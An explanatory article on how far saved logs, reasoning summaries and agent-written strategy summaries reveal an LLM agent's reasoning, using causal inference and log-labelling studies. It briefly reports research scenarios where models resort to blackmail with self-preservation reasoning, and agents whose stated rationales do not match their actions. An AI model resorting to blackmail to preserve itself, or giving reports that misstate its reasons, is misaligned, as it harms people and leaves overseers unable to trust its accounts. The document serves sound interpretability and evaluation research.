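# What Saved Logs and Strategy Summaries Can Show About How an LLM Agent Reasons

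## What an agent's run leaves behind, and what people claim from it

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for its next choice. These agents write and debug programs, browse the web, run experiments and manage simulated stock portfolios, sometimes over thousands of steps. Researchers often study a run afterwards from its saved files, which include a log of actions, a good deal of text in which the agent explains itself and, for programming tasks, a series of program versions. How well one can infer the agent's reasoning from these files depends on which file one reads and exactly what one claims.

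In an invented example, an agent has to write a program that plans short delivery routes, and a grader scores each version by the length of its routes. The first versions use greedy search, which always picks the nearest unvisited address as the next stop. After the score stops improving, the agent writes "greedy search is stuck, switching to beam search". Its next version does use beam search, which keeps several partial routes at once and discards the worst as it goes. Did the agent switch because it had noticed that greedy search was stuck?

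### How a run goes

A language model by itself continues the text it is given and keeps nothing between calls. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call this software the harness and define an agent as a model plus its harness.

In each turn of the routing task's loop, the scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read in that call: the task, the rules, the tool descriptions and the history so far. The model generates a completion, which often opens with written working, followed by a message and a tool call, such as a request to overwrite the program file and run it. The scaffold executes the call, appends the result (such as a score or an error message) to the context and calls the model again. The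 loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

A grader then matches the submission against a known answer, runs tests on it or asks another language model to judge it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision as well, because an erratic judge or a brittle matching rule can produce a misleading score even when the agent's behaviour is clear. In the routing task the grader runs after every version, so the agent also reads the grader's scores.

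The context grows with every turn. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and so use up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. The agent may then have to drop or summarize some older material. A line in a saved log therefore existed at some point in the run, but the model may no longer have had it in context forty steps later.

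### What gets saved and what does not

Logs of an agent's run preserve operational facts best. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared sixteen approaches to logging in detail. Loggers commonly keep each call's inputs, outputs, timing and cost, and the step or agent it belonged to. Fewer keep any reasoning, or the permissions under which the agent acted. Reasoning is harder to log because the model or its provider has to expose it first, whereas software can copy a tool call as it happens.

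Even a very detailed record can leave out the model's hidden reasoning. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that manage share portfolios. The benchmark logs every tool call with its timing and a hash (a short fingerprint of the data), and it stores the agent's stated rationale, its reflections after each round and its memory. A chain of hashes links the rounds, so inconsistent changes to the stored data can be detected. But the benchmark records only how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the models' hidden reasoning used.

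Most run records lack activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads and writes. Only someone who runs the model's weights can capture them. The records usually lack token probabilities too, which would show whether "beam" was nearly certain as the next word or one of several close candidates. In the sample response in OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the field for these probabilities is empty. The exact model version is often uncertain, since a provider can serve successive snapshots under one name.

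The benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each contribute part of the full prompt, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Some of the prompt may never be saved. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a company running an agent may choose not to store inputs, to protect its users' privacy, while a tool's provider sees only the traffic to that tool.

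### Four texts that look alike

Hidden reasoning is the gap that causes most confusion, because other texts sit where it would be and read much like it.

| Text | Who writes it | What it is for | Can a researcher read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The model, before it answers or acts | Working | Seldom with closed models; yes with many open-weight ones |
| Reasoning summary | The provider's summariser | A digest of the hidden working | On request, and it may be empty |
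| Strategy summary | The agent, in its visible output | Stating a plan, a reason or a lesson | Yes |
| Memory notes | The agent or the scaffold | Carrying information into later prompts | Yes, if the scaffold logs them |

OpenAI never returns the raw chain of thought of its hosted models. Developers receive opaque or encrypted items, which they can send back with the next request so the model can keep using the reasoning inside. The GPT-5.6 models do this by default with reasoning from earlier turns. An agent's later actions can therefore be influenced by text that no outside researcher has read. Anthropic omits the thinking text by default on Claude 5 and later models but provides a summary on request. The main alternative is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host its open models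 can pass on the raw text. The choice of model thus limits what a study can examine. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of agents' action sequences, only one of the three models exposed its reasoning, so the check on what reasoning text adds covered one model and one benchmark.

The provider's reasoning summary is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. The model used an average of 1,709 to 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, but the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three prompts. An empty summary evidently does not mean that the model did little reasoning. The team chose not to score even the non-empty summaries because it regarded them as at most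 a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest.

"Greedy search is stuck, switching to beam search" is a strategy summary, which belongs to neither of these kinds. The agent produced it as ordinary output, perhaps because the scaffold asks for a reason with every change. There is separate evidence on whether such summaries are accurate, and some of it is discouraging. Qu and Chen found that their agents' portfolios systematically failed to follow the agents' stated analysis.

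Now suppose the scaffold copies the sentence into a notes file and pastes that file into every later prompt. The same sentence is now also a memory note. van Duijn and colleagues liken this kind of storage to a notebook, and cite the philosophical argument that a notebook its owner reliably consults functions as memory and should count as part of the thinking system.

Saved notes and new reasoning can have quite different effects, which a study would miss if it counted both as "the agent's reasoning". In the task used in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), generating new reasoning at each step reduced the agent's lock violations, the errors studied there, far more than keeping its earlier reasoning did. Saved notes did help an agent that produced no reasoning, but they went out of date when the situation changed.

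### Five claims about one switch

Someone who has just read the routing log could write in good faith, "The agent realised that greedy search was stuck, so it switched to beam search." That sentence combines several claims that need different evidence and can be ordered from weakest to strongest.

The most basic claims describe behaviour. For example, after three versions without a better score, the agent wrote that it was stuck, and the next version replaced greedy search with beam search. A reader can confirm this from the log and the difference between the two program files, after checking that the new code really keeps several routes under consideration and is not greedy search under another name. A description can also cover many runs, such as that agents change algorithm within two versions of a plateau in 30 runs out of 40. This kind of claim needs definitions of "plateau" and "change"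 that two readers would apply in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a written rubric, with human checks on runs that were not used to draft it.

The next kind of claim is a prediction, for example, that when an agent writes that it is stuck, its next version will use a different algorithm. A researcher can test this rule by fixing it in advance and trying it on new runs. Even if the rule predicts well, it may not show what caused the switch, since flat scores could lead the agent both to write that it is stuck and to change algorithms. For the one model in *Divergent Paths* with readable reasoning, the reasoning text alone strongly predicted how a run would end, scoring up to 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 perfectly separates successes from failures. The text therefore reflects how the run is going, but it might not affect the outcome.

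An input-level causal claim goes further: had the scores kept rising, the agent would have stayed with greedy search. This concerns something that did not happen, and the log of one run cannot contain it. The researcher has to restart the agent from the saved point with rising scores in place of the flat ones, and compare its choices with those in restarts that keep the flat scores. In the notation of causal inference, do(X = x) means that someone has set X by hand instead of merely observing it, and the claim reads

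P(beam search | do(scores = flat)) > P(beam search | do(scores = rising)).

Both sides are probabilities because a model samples its output and may choose differently on each restart, so a single altered rerun proves little. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for behavioural tests of AI systems, lists such altered environments among its priorities, along with recovering strategies from sequences of actions. Kirgis and colleagues, writing about log analysis, likewise say that causal claims require an experimental or quasi-experimental design. This conflicts slightly with their remark that "only logs reveal how and why", because logs are good evidence of how something happened, but a claim about why it happened needs such a design under their rule.

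From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's interface discards a hidden reasoning item if anyone has edited the history before it, which can confound such experiments. A researcher who rewrites an early score and restarts the agent ten steps later has changed the score and also removed the hidden reasoning that followed it. Deleting whole items does not by itself trigger this, nor does adding new items after the reasoning.

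The fourth claim is that the written sentence carried the effect. Here the scores stay flat and only the text changes. The researcher deletes the sentence, or replaces it with "greedy search is fine, tuning the distance formula", and samples the next version many times:

P(beam search | do(scores = flat), do(text = "stuck")) against P(beam search | do(scores = flat), do(text = "fine")).

If beam search appears equally often under both, the sentence accompanied the switch but did not cause it. Which of the four texts the researcher edits matters a great deal. A hosted model may have settled on beam search in a hidden chain of thought before it began the visible sentence, and editing that sentence does not change the hidden reasoning. Results can be more definite when the reasoning is visible. In the experiments in *Computation, Not Memory*, the action followed the stated reasoning, whereas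 readouts of the state without reasoning did not explain the action.

The strongest claim is the internal causal claim, that a state inside the model representing "this search is stuck" caused it to choose beam search. The log reader makes this claim by writing "realised". Supporting it would take activations and an experiment that changes them. Logs from ten thousand more routing runs would make the description more precise and the prediction more reliable, but they would not strengthen the internal claim.

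### Three levels of evidence

van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence itself in a way that shows where the break in this ladder falls. At the behavioural level, researchers treat the model as a black box and test what it does. At the representational level they ask what information its activations encode, mostly with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read some property off the activations. At the mechanistic level they alter the activations and watch whether behaviour changes, which tests whether the model uses the information.

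For the routing agent, a representational study would try to read "the scores have levelled off" from activations across many runs. Success would not be enough to show that the model encodes and uses this information, because a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model, and a model may encode something it never uses. A mechanistic study would push the activations towards "levelled off" while the scores were still rising, and check whether the agent abandoned greedy search.

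Researchers have done this for a much simpler system, Othello-GPT, a small model from 2023. It was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and was never given the board. They used probes to recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations. When they edited the board position in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal for the edited board.

The first four claims about the beam-search switch are all behavioural. Even a careful replay with altered scores or text tests only how outputs change with inputs. Only the internal claim needs representational or mechanistic evidence, and there is almost none for agents. van Duijn and colleagues tabulated the evidence on five topics: linguistic understanding, world models, theory of mind (the ability to track what others believe), self-knowledge and consciousness. For agents studied in interaction,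 their table lists no mechanistic evidence on any topic and only one representational entry, an assessment of agent designs against a theory of consciousness. Even the behavioural evidence is mostly sparse.

This is partly because work on activations requires access to a model's weights, which confines most researchers to small models and narrow tasks. Developers of frontier models can study their own systems, but outsiders then have trouble replicating the results.

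## Why one record fits several inner processes

Because there is so little evidence from activations, most claims about an agent's reasons rest on what it wrote and did. Different inner processes can produce the same text and actions with the same frequencies. When they do, more logs improve the estimates of those frequencies but don't show which process produced them. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, gives a precise account of this problem. It also describes the exceptions, and language models come closer to some of them than people do.

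### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels. The first is association, such as how often the agent took an action A among runs in which it wrote a summary S. This is P(A | S), and anyone with enough logs can count it. The second is intervention, or how often the agent would take A if someone set its summary to S, written P(A | do(S)). The third is counterfactual and concerns a run that has already happened. If the agent wrote S and did A in that run, what would it have done had it written something else?

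*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how far the levels can diverge. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of the people who took it survive, against 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug looks beneficial in the records because doctors gave it mostly to the patients it helps. At the counterfactual level, about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived had they taken it.

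All these figures come from one structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and random background factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. Someone who knows the equations can calculate answers at every level, but a researcher normally has only data that the equations produced. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. Here "almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

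For every causal model, there is another that generates the same observations but in which interventions have different effects. Part of the proof shows how to build this second model by removing the causal links between the observed variables and having one hidden common cause produce all their correlations.

### Two models, one table

To apply the recipe to the routing agent, let S = 1 when the agent writes in its summary that greedy search is stuck and S = 0 when it proposes more tuning. Let A = 1 when the agent switches to beam search in the next version and A = 0 when it keeps greedy search.

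In Model 1, the common-cause model, a hidden state H is 0 or 1 with equal chance. It might be a conclusion the agent reached in reasoning that nobody saved. The summary matches H with probability 0.9 and so does the action, independently of each other. The agent then writes "stuck" and switches with probability

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41,

and writes "stuck" but keeps greedy search with probability

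0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

In Model 2, the steering model, there is no hidden state. The summary is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the action matches the summary with probability 0.82. The same two probabilities are 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 and 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. By symmetry the other two cells agree as well, so both models give this table:

| Summary | Switches to beam search (A = 1) | Keeps greedy search (A = 0) |
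|---|---|---|
| "Stuck" (S = 1) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| "Tuning" (S = 0) | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Under either model the agent switches after 82% of "stuck" summaries and 18% of "tuning" summaries. Now suppose a researcher sets the summary by hand. In the common-cause model this cuts the tie between S and H and leaves the action alone, so

P(A = 1 | do(S = 1)) − P(A = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

In the steering model the action still follows the summary:

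P(A = 1 | do(S = 1)) − P(A = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

A million logged runs would let us estimate the four cells to three decimal places, but we still could not distinguish the two models. Knowing that the agent wrote the summary before it acted does not help either, since that can be true in both models.

The table also fits any mixture of the two models. If an agent works like the steering model in a quarter of its runs and like the common-cause model in the rest, the table stays the same and the effect is 0.16. Without any assumption about the hidden state, the data only put bounds on the effect. The agent wrote "stuck" without being forced to in half the runs, and it both wrote "stuck" and switched in 0.41 of all runs. The data don't show whether it would have switched in the other half if it had been forced to write "stuck", so P(A = 1 | do(S = 1)) lies between 0.41 and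 0.91. The same reasoning puts P(A = 1 | do(S = 0)) between 0.09 and 0.59. The effect therefore lies between −0.18 and 0.82, so it could be negative, zero or positive.

### Agents that look the same until someone moves the pill

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated the problem before LLM agents existed. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), they put two small trained neural networks in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor was grass or sand, and each floor type always appeared with the pill on the same side. One agent had trained only in mazes with this pairing, and the other on all four combinations of floor and side.

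When the pill lay on the left, both agents went left with probability 0.996. The researchers then randomly switched the pill's position without changing the floor. The broadly trained agent still found a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but the narrowly trained agent's probability fell to 0.536 because it had been following the floor. Someone who had watched only successful runs would have concluded that both agents were going after the pill.

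In this maze the analyst could see the confounder, the floor type, and still could not have worked out the answer from the original runs. The two quantities are

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor),

where each sum runs over grass and sand. The lower line, known as the adjustment formula, weights the two floors by how common they are overall. It needs to know what the agent does when the pill is on the left and the floor is the one that usually goes with the right. The original mazes never presented that combination, so recording the confounder more carefully would not have helped.

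Déletang and colleagues found a similar gap for memory, which bears more directly on agents that keep notes. A cue at the start of a corridor indicated which way to turn at the end. After a grass cue, an agent with internal memory turned correctly with probability 0.996, and one without it did so with probability 0.990. The agent without memory walked along a different wall depending on the cue, so its position recorded the cue. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the probability of a correct turn stayed at 0.996 for the agent with memory but fell to 0.107 for the other.

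In their last relevant case, as with a summary and an action, either side could be following the other. Two agents step left or right together. One leads, and the other copies it 90% of the time and moves at random otherwise. Observation alone leaves each agent equally likely to be the leader. When the researchers forced the red agent to step left and the blue agent went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.823. When blue also went left, it fell only to 0.361. One forced move therefore gives some evidence of who leads, but a firm answer takes several. A strategy summary can likewise copy a choice the agent has already made in hidden reasoning.

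### One action, several plans, any goal

An agent's plan may leave no trace in the record of the step it explains. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe an agent that investigates a database outage. In one run, it checks the listener, the process that accepts incoming connections, because it plans to go through the infrastructure layer by layer from the top down. In another, it checks the listener because it spotted "TNS" in the error message. The tool call and saved state at that step are the same in both runs. Vispute and Kadam call this intent multiplicity.

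The right change would make the runs differ. If "TNS" were removed from the error message, the agent with the top-down plan should still get to the listener, while the agent that reacted to the code may look elsewhere. Later steps may also differ if the listener turns out to be healthy and the agents have to choose where to go next. Intent multiplicity is therefore mostly a problem when interpreting a single step.

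As a remedy, Vispute and Kadam propose having the agent record its intent in a structured field as it acts, which makes intentions easier to compare across thousands of runs. The two-model problem remains because the field is one more S, and they acknowledge that it holds only what the agent reports about its reasoning. Their non-identifiability argument is narrower than its name suggests. They accept that a rationale may be recoverable from the model's saved text, and deny only that one can reliably reconstruct it in a standard form.

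Even knowing what an agent would do in every possible situation is not enough to determine its goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied attempts to infer what people want from how they behave. They split behaviour into a reward function, which rates how good each action is in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every state. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy.

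It is natural to reply that such planners are contrived and that one should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and reward function, and found that this does not help. These three explanations all fit any given policy:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs the policy regardless.
- The agent gets reward for doing exactly what the policy does, and its planner picks the most rewarding action.
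- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what the policy does, and its planner picks the least rewarding action.

All three explanations are about as short as possible, and the one a person would find reasonable is probably longer. The reasonable explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, with the opposite reward function and a planner that works against it. Judged by length, "the routing agent wants short routes and is good at finding them" has almost no advantage over "the routing agent wants long routes and is reliably wrong about how to get them".

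Nobody believes the second description, and the theorem gives no reason to. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people share assumptions about how wants relate to actions. Their simplicity result also depends on the programming language used to measure length, and fails in some contrived languages. Still, a claim about an agent's goal needs an assumption about its competence that does not come from its behaviour. A study that says an agent "was trying to" raise its score should state what it assumes the agent understood.

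The theorem assumes the agent's policy is known, so it already accounts for the result of every experiment in which researchers change the agent's situation and observe its behavior. Restarting an agent with altered scores can distinguish the common-cause model from the steering model, but it can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

### What is different about a language model

Each new token from a language model depends on only a few things, whereas people carry private states from one moment to the next that an observer can never fully list. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a paper on causal models of language models, represents each new token as a function of the input, the tokens generated so far and a random number drawn at that step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, extends this to whole runs, treating each action as a draw from probabilities that depend on the full context at that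 step.

The weights, the settings and the full context together determine the probabilities of the next output. The model may well compute something like "this search is stuck" in its activations, but it computes this from the context and has to do so again in the next call. Only text (or images, where the model accepts them) and changes the agent has made outside the model, such as edits to files, carry over from one call to the next.

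This gives the log reader something that students of human behaviour rarely have. Let c be everything in the context before the summary begins. The summary depends on c and one set of random numbers, and the action depends on c, the summary and a fresh set. Once c is held constant, nothing is left that could push the summary and the action in the same direction, and so

P(A | S = s, c) = P(A | do(S = s), c).

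With c fixed, observing tells us as much as intervening. This is an instance of a general rule that Bareinboim and colleagues use to define causal networks. If we know the values of all of a variable's direct causes, it makes no difference whether somebody set those values or they arose on their own.

In effect, sampling noise runs a small natural experiment. At the same point in the same task, the agent sometimes writes "stuck" and sometimes "tuning", and which one it writes depends on a random number that has nothing to do with the state of the search. Suppose that H in the common-cause model was never hidden, and was simply whether the scores in the context were flat or rising. In 1,000 runs one would then expect these counts:

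| Scores in context | Summary | Runs | Runs that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | "Stuck" | 450 | 405 (90%) |
| Flat | "Tuning" | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Rising | "Stuck" | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Rising | "Tuning" | 450 | 45 (10%) |

The rows add up to the earlier table, with 410 switches after 500 "stuck" summaries and 90 after 500 "tuning" summaries. Within each context, however, the summary makes no difference to how often the agent switches. Under the steering model, the switch rates would be 82% after "stuck" and 18% after "tuning" whether the scores were flat or rising, so the log alone would be enough to tell which model is right.

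In practice the experiment usually has very few samples. Logs are most useful for it at the first step, where runs of the same task still share a context. By step forty each run has its own history and supplies only one sample from it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying a single sampled chain of thought is inadequate for understanding causal influence, so they sample many continuations instead. In scenarios where models resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision. A researcher who can't restart runs has to group similar contexts, and the quality of the comparison then depends on how closely those contexts match.

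What the agent writes in a given context also has to vary. If it writes "stuck" every time, there are no other entries to compare with that one. Mahale (2026) makes the same point in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* about resampling a step whose outcome never changes. The estimated effect is exactly zero however decisive the step was, which Mahale calls the absence of a measurement.

For hosted models, context does not completely fix the probabilities. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a server may process a request in a batch with other users' requests, and the batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding and occasionally leads to a different word. Mahale cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and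 got 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Other users' traffic is unlikely to be related to whether a route planner is stuck, so for most purposes this variation just adds noise, but researchers cannot count on reproducing a run exactly.

### How hidden reasoning gets in the way

Everything above depends on having all of c, and a hidden chain of thought removes part of it. If the model reasons privately, then writes a summary, then calls a tool, the private text can shape both the summary and the tool call, so it plays the same role as H. The four rows of the last table then reduce to two, and the reader again has only the 82% and 18% figures, with no way to tell which model applies.

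Hidden text can also persist from one call to the next. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tells developers to keep the reasoning in context through a series of tool calls and drop it only after the model has given a final message. The agent can therefore see its earliest reasoning for much of a long run. People who host gpt-oss themselves can save this text and put it back into c, which the encrypted items from OpenAI's hosted models do not allow. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* advises developers to hand those items back because the model works better with them, but doing so also makes the agent's log harder to interpret.

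How much this matters depends on how closely the action follows the reasoning, and at least for small models it can follow very closely. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Qwen3-8B had to track whether a file was locked. In 39 pairs of histories, it moved the locked file when given reasoning written for the unlocked version. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered whether it moved the file in at most two pairs. A log of the history without the reasoning would have omitted nearly everything that decided the action.

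In some designs, one agent plans and a separate agent executes, and the executor receives only the task and the planner's summary. The planner's hidden reasoning can then reach the executor only through that summary. The executor may also do hidden reasoning, but this comes after the summary and is part of how the summary affects the executor's actions.

### When a log does identify an effect

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. It says that data alone are not enough, and much of causal inference consists of finding assumptions that make up the difference. For the effect of a summary on the next action, a log is enough under these conditions:

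1. The log holds everything that could influence both the summary and the action. That includes the full prompt, all earlier text, any hidden reasoning, and whatever the agent could read in files or on websites at the time.
2. Each kind of summary turns up reasonably often in the same contexts. The maze runs failed here.
3. The model, its settings and the scaffold stay the same across the runs, and the action gets its own random draws.
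4. A summary that someone put in by hand would act like the same summary when the agent writes it. This is doubtful for broad labels, because "stuck" covers many sentences, and some of them also name beam search.
5. Nobody selected the runs by how they ended. If good scores come from either accurate summaries or beam search, and the scaffold deletes low-scoring runs, the surviving runs will show a link between the two that the agent never had.

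An open-weight model run on a researcher's own machine, with every prompt saved, can meet most of these conditions. A hosted model with hidden reasoning fails the first in any step where it reasons privately before writing its summary, unless a design like the planner and executor keeps that reasoning away from the action.

Mahale turns requirements of this kind into a specification for logs. It requires the inputs and outputs of every step, the source of each random draw, the probabilities at the moment of sampling, the versions of the model and the serving software, and the state of anything external that a tool read. According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already record enough to reconstruct the steps of a run in order, but identifying what caused a result requires the other information too. Recording the randomness takes no extra work if developers plan for it, but it is impossible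 to add afterwards. Nobody has yet tried the specification on a deployed system.

### The one run that happened

Even with all of this in place, a log gives only the effect of summaries across runs. People often want to know about one run, such as whether an agent that wrote "stuck" and switched would also have switched if it had written "tuning". This is a counterfactual question, and experiments do not settle such questions in general. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models of a patient who took a treatment and died. The models give the same outcome for every possible trial but differ on whether the patient would have lived without the treatment.

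The steering model has the same gap. It gives the agent a 0.82 probability of switching after "stuck" and 0.18 after "tuning", but doesn't specify how chance enters. Perhaps a single random draw determines whether the action matches the summary. The action matched "stuck" in this run, so it would also have matched "tuning", and the chance of a switch would have been 0. Or perhaps each summary has a separate draw. In that case, the result after "stuck" is no evidence of what would have happened after "tuning", and the chance of a switch would have been 0.18.

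*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes keeping the random numbers the sampler used and changing only the text. Because those numbers favoured a switch the first time, this method puts the chance of a switch at about 0.22. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, prefers drawing new random numbers, arguing that a language model's sampling is meant to be random and that its result for one prompt carries no information about its result for another. On this view, the answer is a probability, found by running the model on the changed text. Beckers accepts that reusing the random numbers has some uses, such as comparing models with fewer samples, but objects to it for explanations because it favours outputs close to the original.

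If no one can rerun the agent, any estimate of what it would have done in another situation has to come from knowledge of similar agents. Déletang and colleagues watched an unknown agent take a red pill in one room and estimated a 0.992 probability that it would have taken the red pill in the other room. They could do so only because they assumed that every agent preferred either red or green pills, and because they had trained one of each kind for comparison.

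## Action logs: from tool calls to findings about behaviour

Questions about how agents usually behave are easier to answer than questions about a single run, and the action log is the best record to use. A raw log is a long list of commands and outputs. To show that one agent tests its code more than another, for example, a researcher has to parse the calls, sort them into kinds of action, compute statistics and compare runs. Each step can introduce errors that can't be seen in the final number.

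### Turning calls into labels

Parsing means pairing each call with its result and deciding what counts as one action. If the routing agent sends a single shell command that rewrites its program, runs it and prints the score, that could be one action or three. Log formats also differ between agents. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) covers 120 runs, 40 from each of three bug-fixing agents. Two of the agents saved structured logs, but for the third, AutoCodeRover, the researchers had to find the calls by looking for tool names. They sorted actions into eight categories, such as searching, generating a fix and running tests, and dropped the 8.3% that fitted none of them. The dropped actions included malformed calls from AutoCodeRover, which were common in its failed runs, so a profile of its failures leaves out some of what went wrong.

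Tool names are a poor basis for comparing agents because agents can carry out the same operation with different tools. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its recognised edits with the built-in editing tool in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, but only 37.0% in a generic scaffold, where it often edited files through shell commands instead. Counting only calls to the editing tool would wrongly suggest that the model edited far less in the generic scaffold. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore wrote rules that assign each call to one of ten operations, whichever tool carries it out. The rules also label the kind of file involved, the kind of change and the way the agent read a file. They applied the rules to 143,209 runs by 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings.

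Fixed rules work for commands but not for an agent's written thoughts. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to pick out phrases from both the thoughts and the actions, and label them with a taxonomy called Act-ONOMY. The taxonomy has 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. The team built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers, so its categories reflect how researchers describe agents. A "reasoning" tag marks text that reads like reasoning, but doesn't measure what the model computed.

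### How accurate the labels are

Badertdinov and Golubev checked their rules on 500 calls from runs they had not used to write the rules. Six language models labelled the same calls, and a label became the reference when at least five models agreed on it.

| What the rules label | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|
| Read mode (a direct read or scrolling further through a file) | 96.6% |
| Primary operation (search, edit, test and so on) | 82.4% |
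| Target-file role (test file or other file) | 77.0% |
| Mutation type (create, edit, delete or mixed) | 68.8% |

The figures leave out calls on which the models could not agree, which probably makes the rules look better than they are. But the sample deliberately included many rare operations, which probably makes the rules look worse than they would on a typical log.

A bigger concern is that language models may share the same mistakes. When people labelled 90 phrases for Gao and colleagues, they agreed on 85.9% of the top-level actions, 48.4% of the sub-actions and only 29.7% of the finest categories. Three language models agreed with one another much more on the finest categories, scoring about 0.65 against 0.27 for people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The samples were different, and the models' score covers only phrases that all three had picked out. Still,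 agreement among models is not enough to show that a fine distinction is real. Counts look usable for the ten top-level actions, but mostly not for the 120 finest categories.

Errors also compound when a researcher studies sequences of calls. If each label had an 82.4% chance of being right and the errors were independent, four labels in a row would all be right only 46% of the time (0.824⁴). Badertdinov and Golubev audited only single calls, so the accuracy of their sequence measures is unknown.

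Uneven error rates are worse than uniform ones because they can create false differences between agents. Suppose a parser recognises 95% of edits made with an editing tool but only 70% of those made with scripts. If one agent makes 20 edits with the tool and another makes 20 with scripts, they would appear to make about 19 and 14. A larger sample would make this false difference look more certain.

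### Statistics that reverse when the comparison changes

A researcher can use the labelled sequence to compute the length of a run, the share of each action, the time of the first edit or the most common strings of actions. Bouzenia and Pradel looked at strings of four actions. One agent, RepairAgent, tended to alternate between proposing fixes and exploring the code in its successful runs, but often proposed one fix after another in its failed runs.

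Some of these measures have judgements built into them. Badertdinov and Golubev count every call after the last successful edit or passing test as part of an "unproductive tail", so an agent that carefully rereads its finished work scores as less productive.

The choice of which runs to compare matters even more than the choice of measure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents that had attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Task difficulty confounds this comparison, because agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

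The second comparison does not isolate the effect of length either, since better agents may take more steps. Neither result shows whether making an agent work longer would help it.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents solved more tasks if they waited longer before their first edit or spent a larger share of their steps on validation. Each agent's habits barely changed from task to task, so these findings are effectively comparisons of 19 agents, and a strong model may both read before editing and write better fixes. Rombaut (2026) reports in *Inside the Scaffold* that Chen and colleagues used prompts to add or remove testing and found that success rates changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. That experiment covered only tests the agents wrote themselves, which are one part of validation, but it suggests that heavy testing is partly a sign of a good agent rather than the cause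 of its success.

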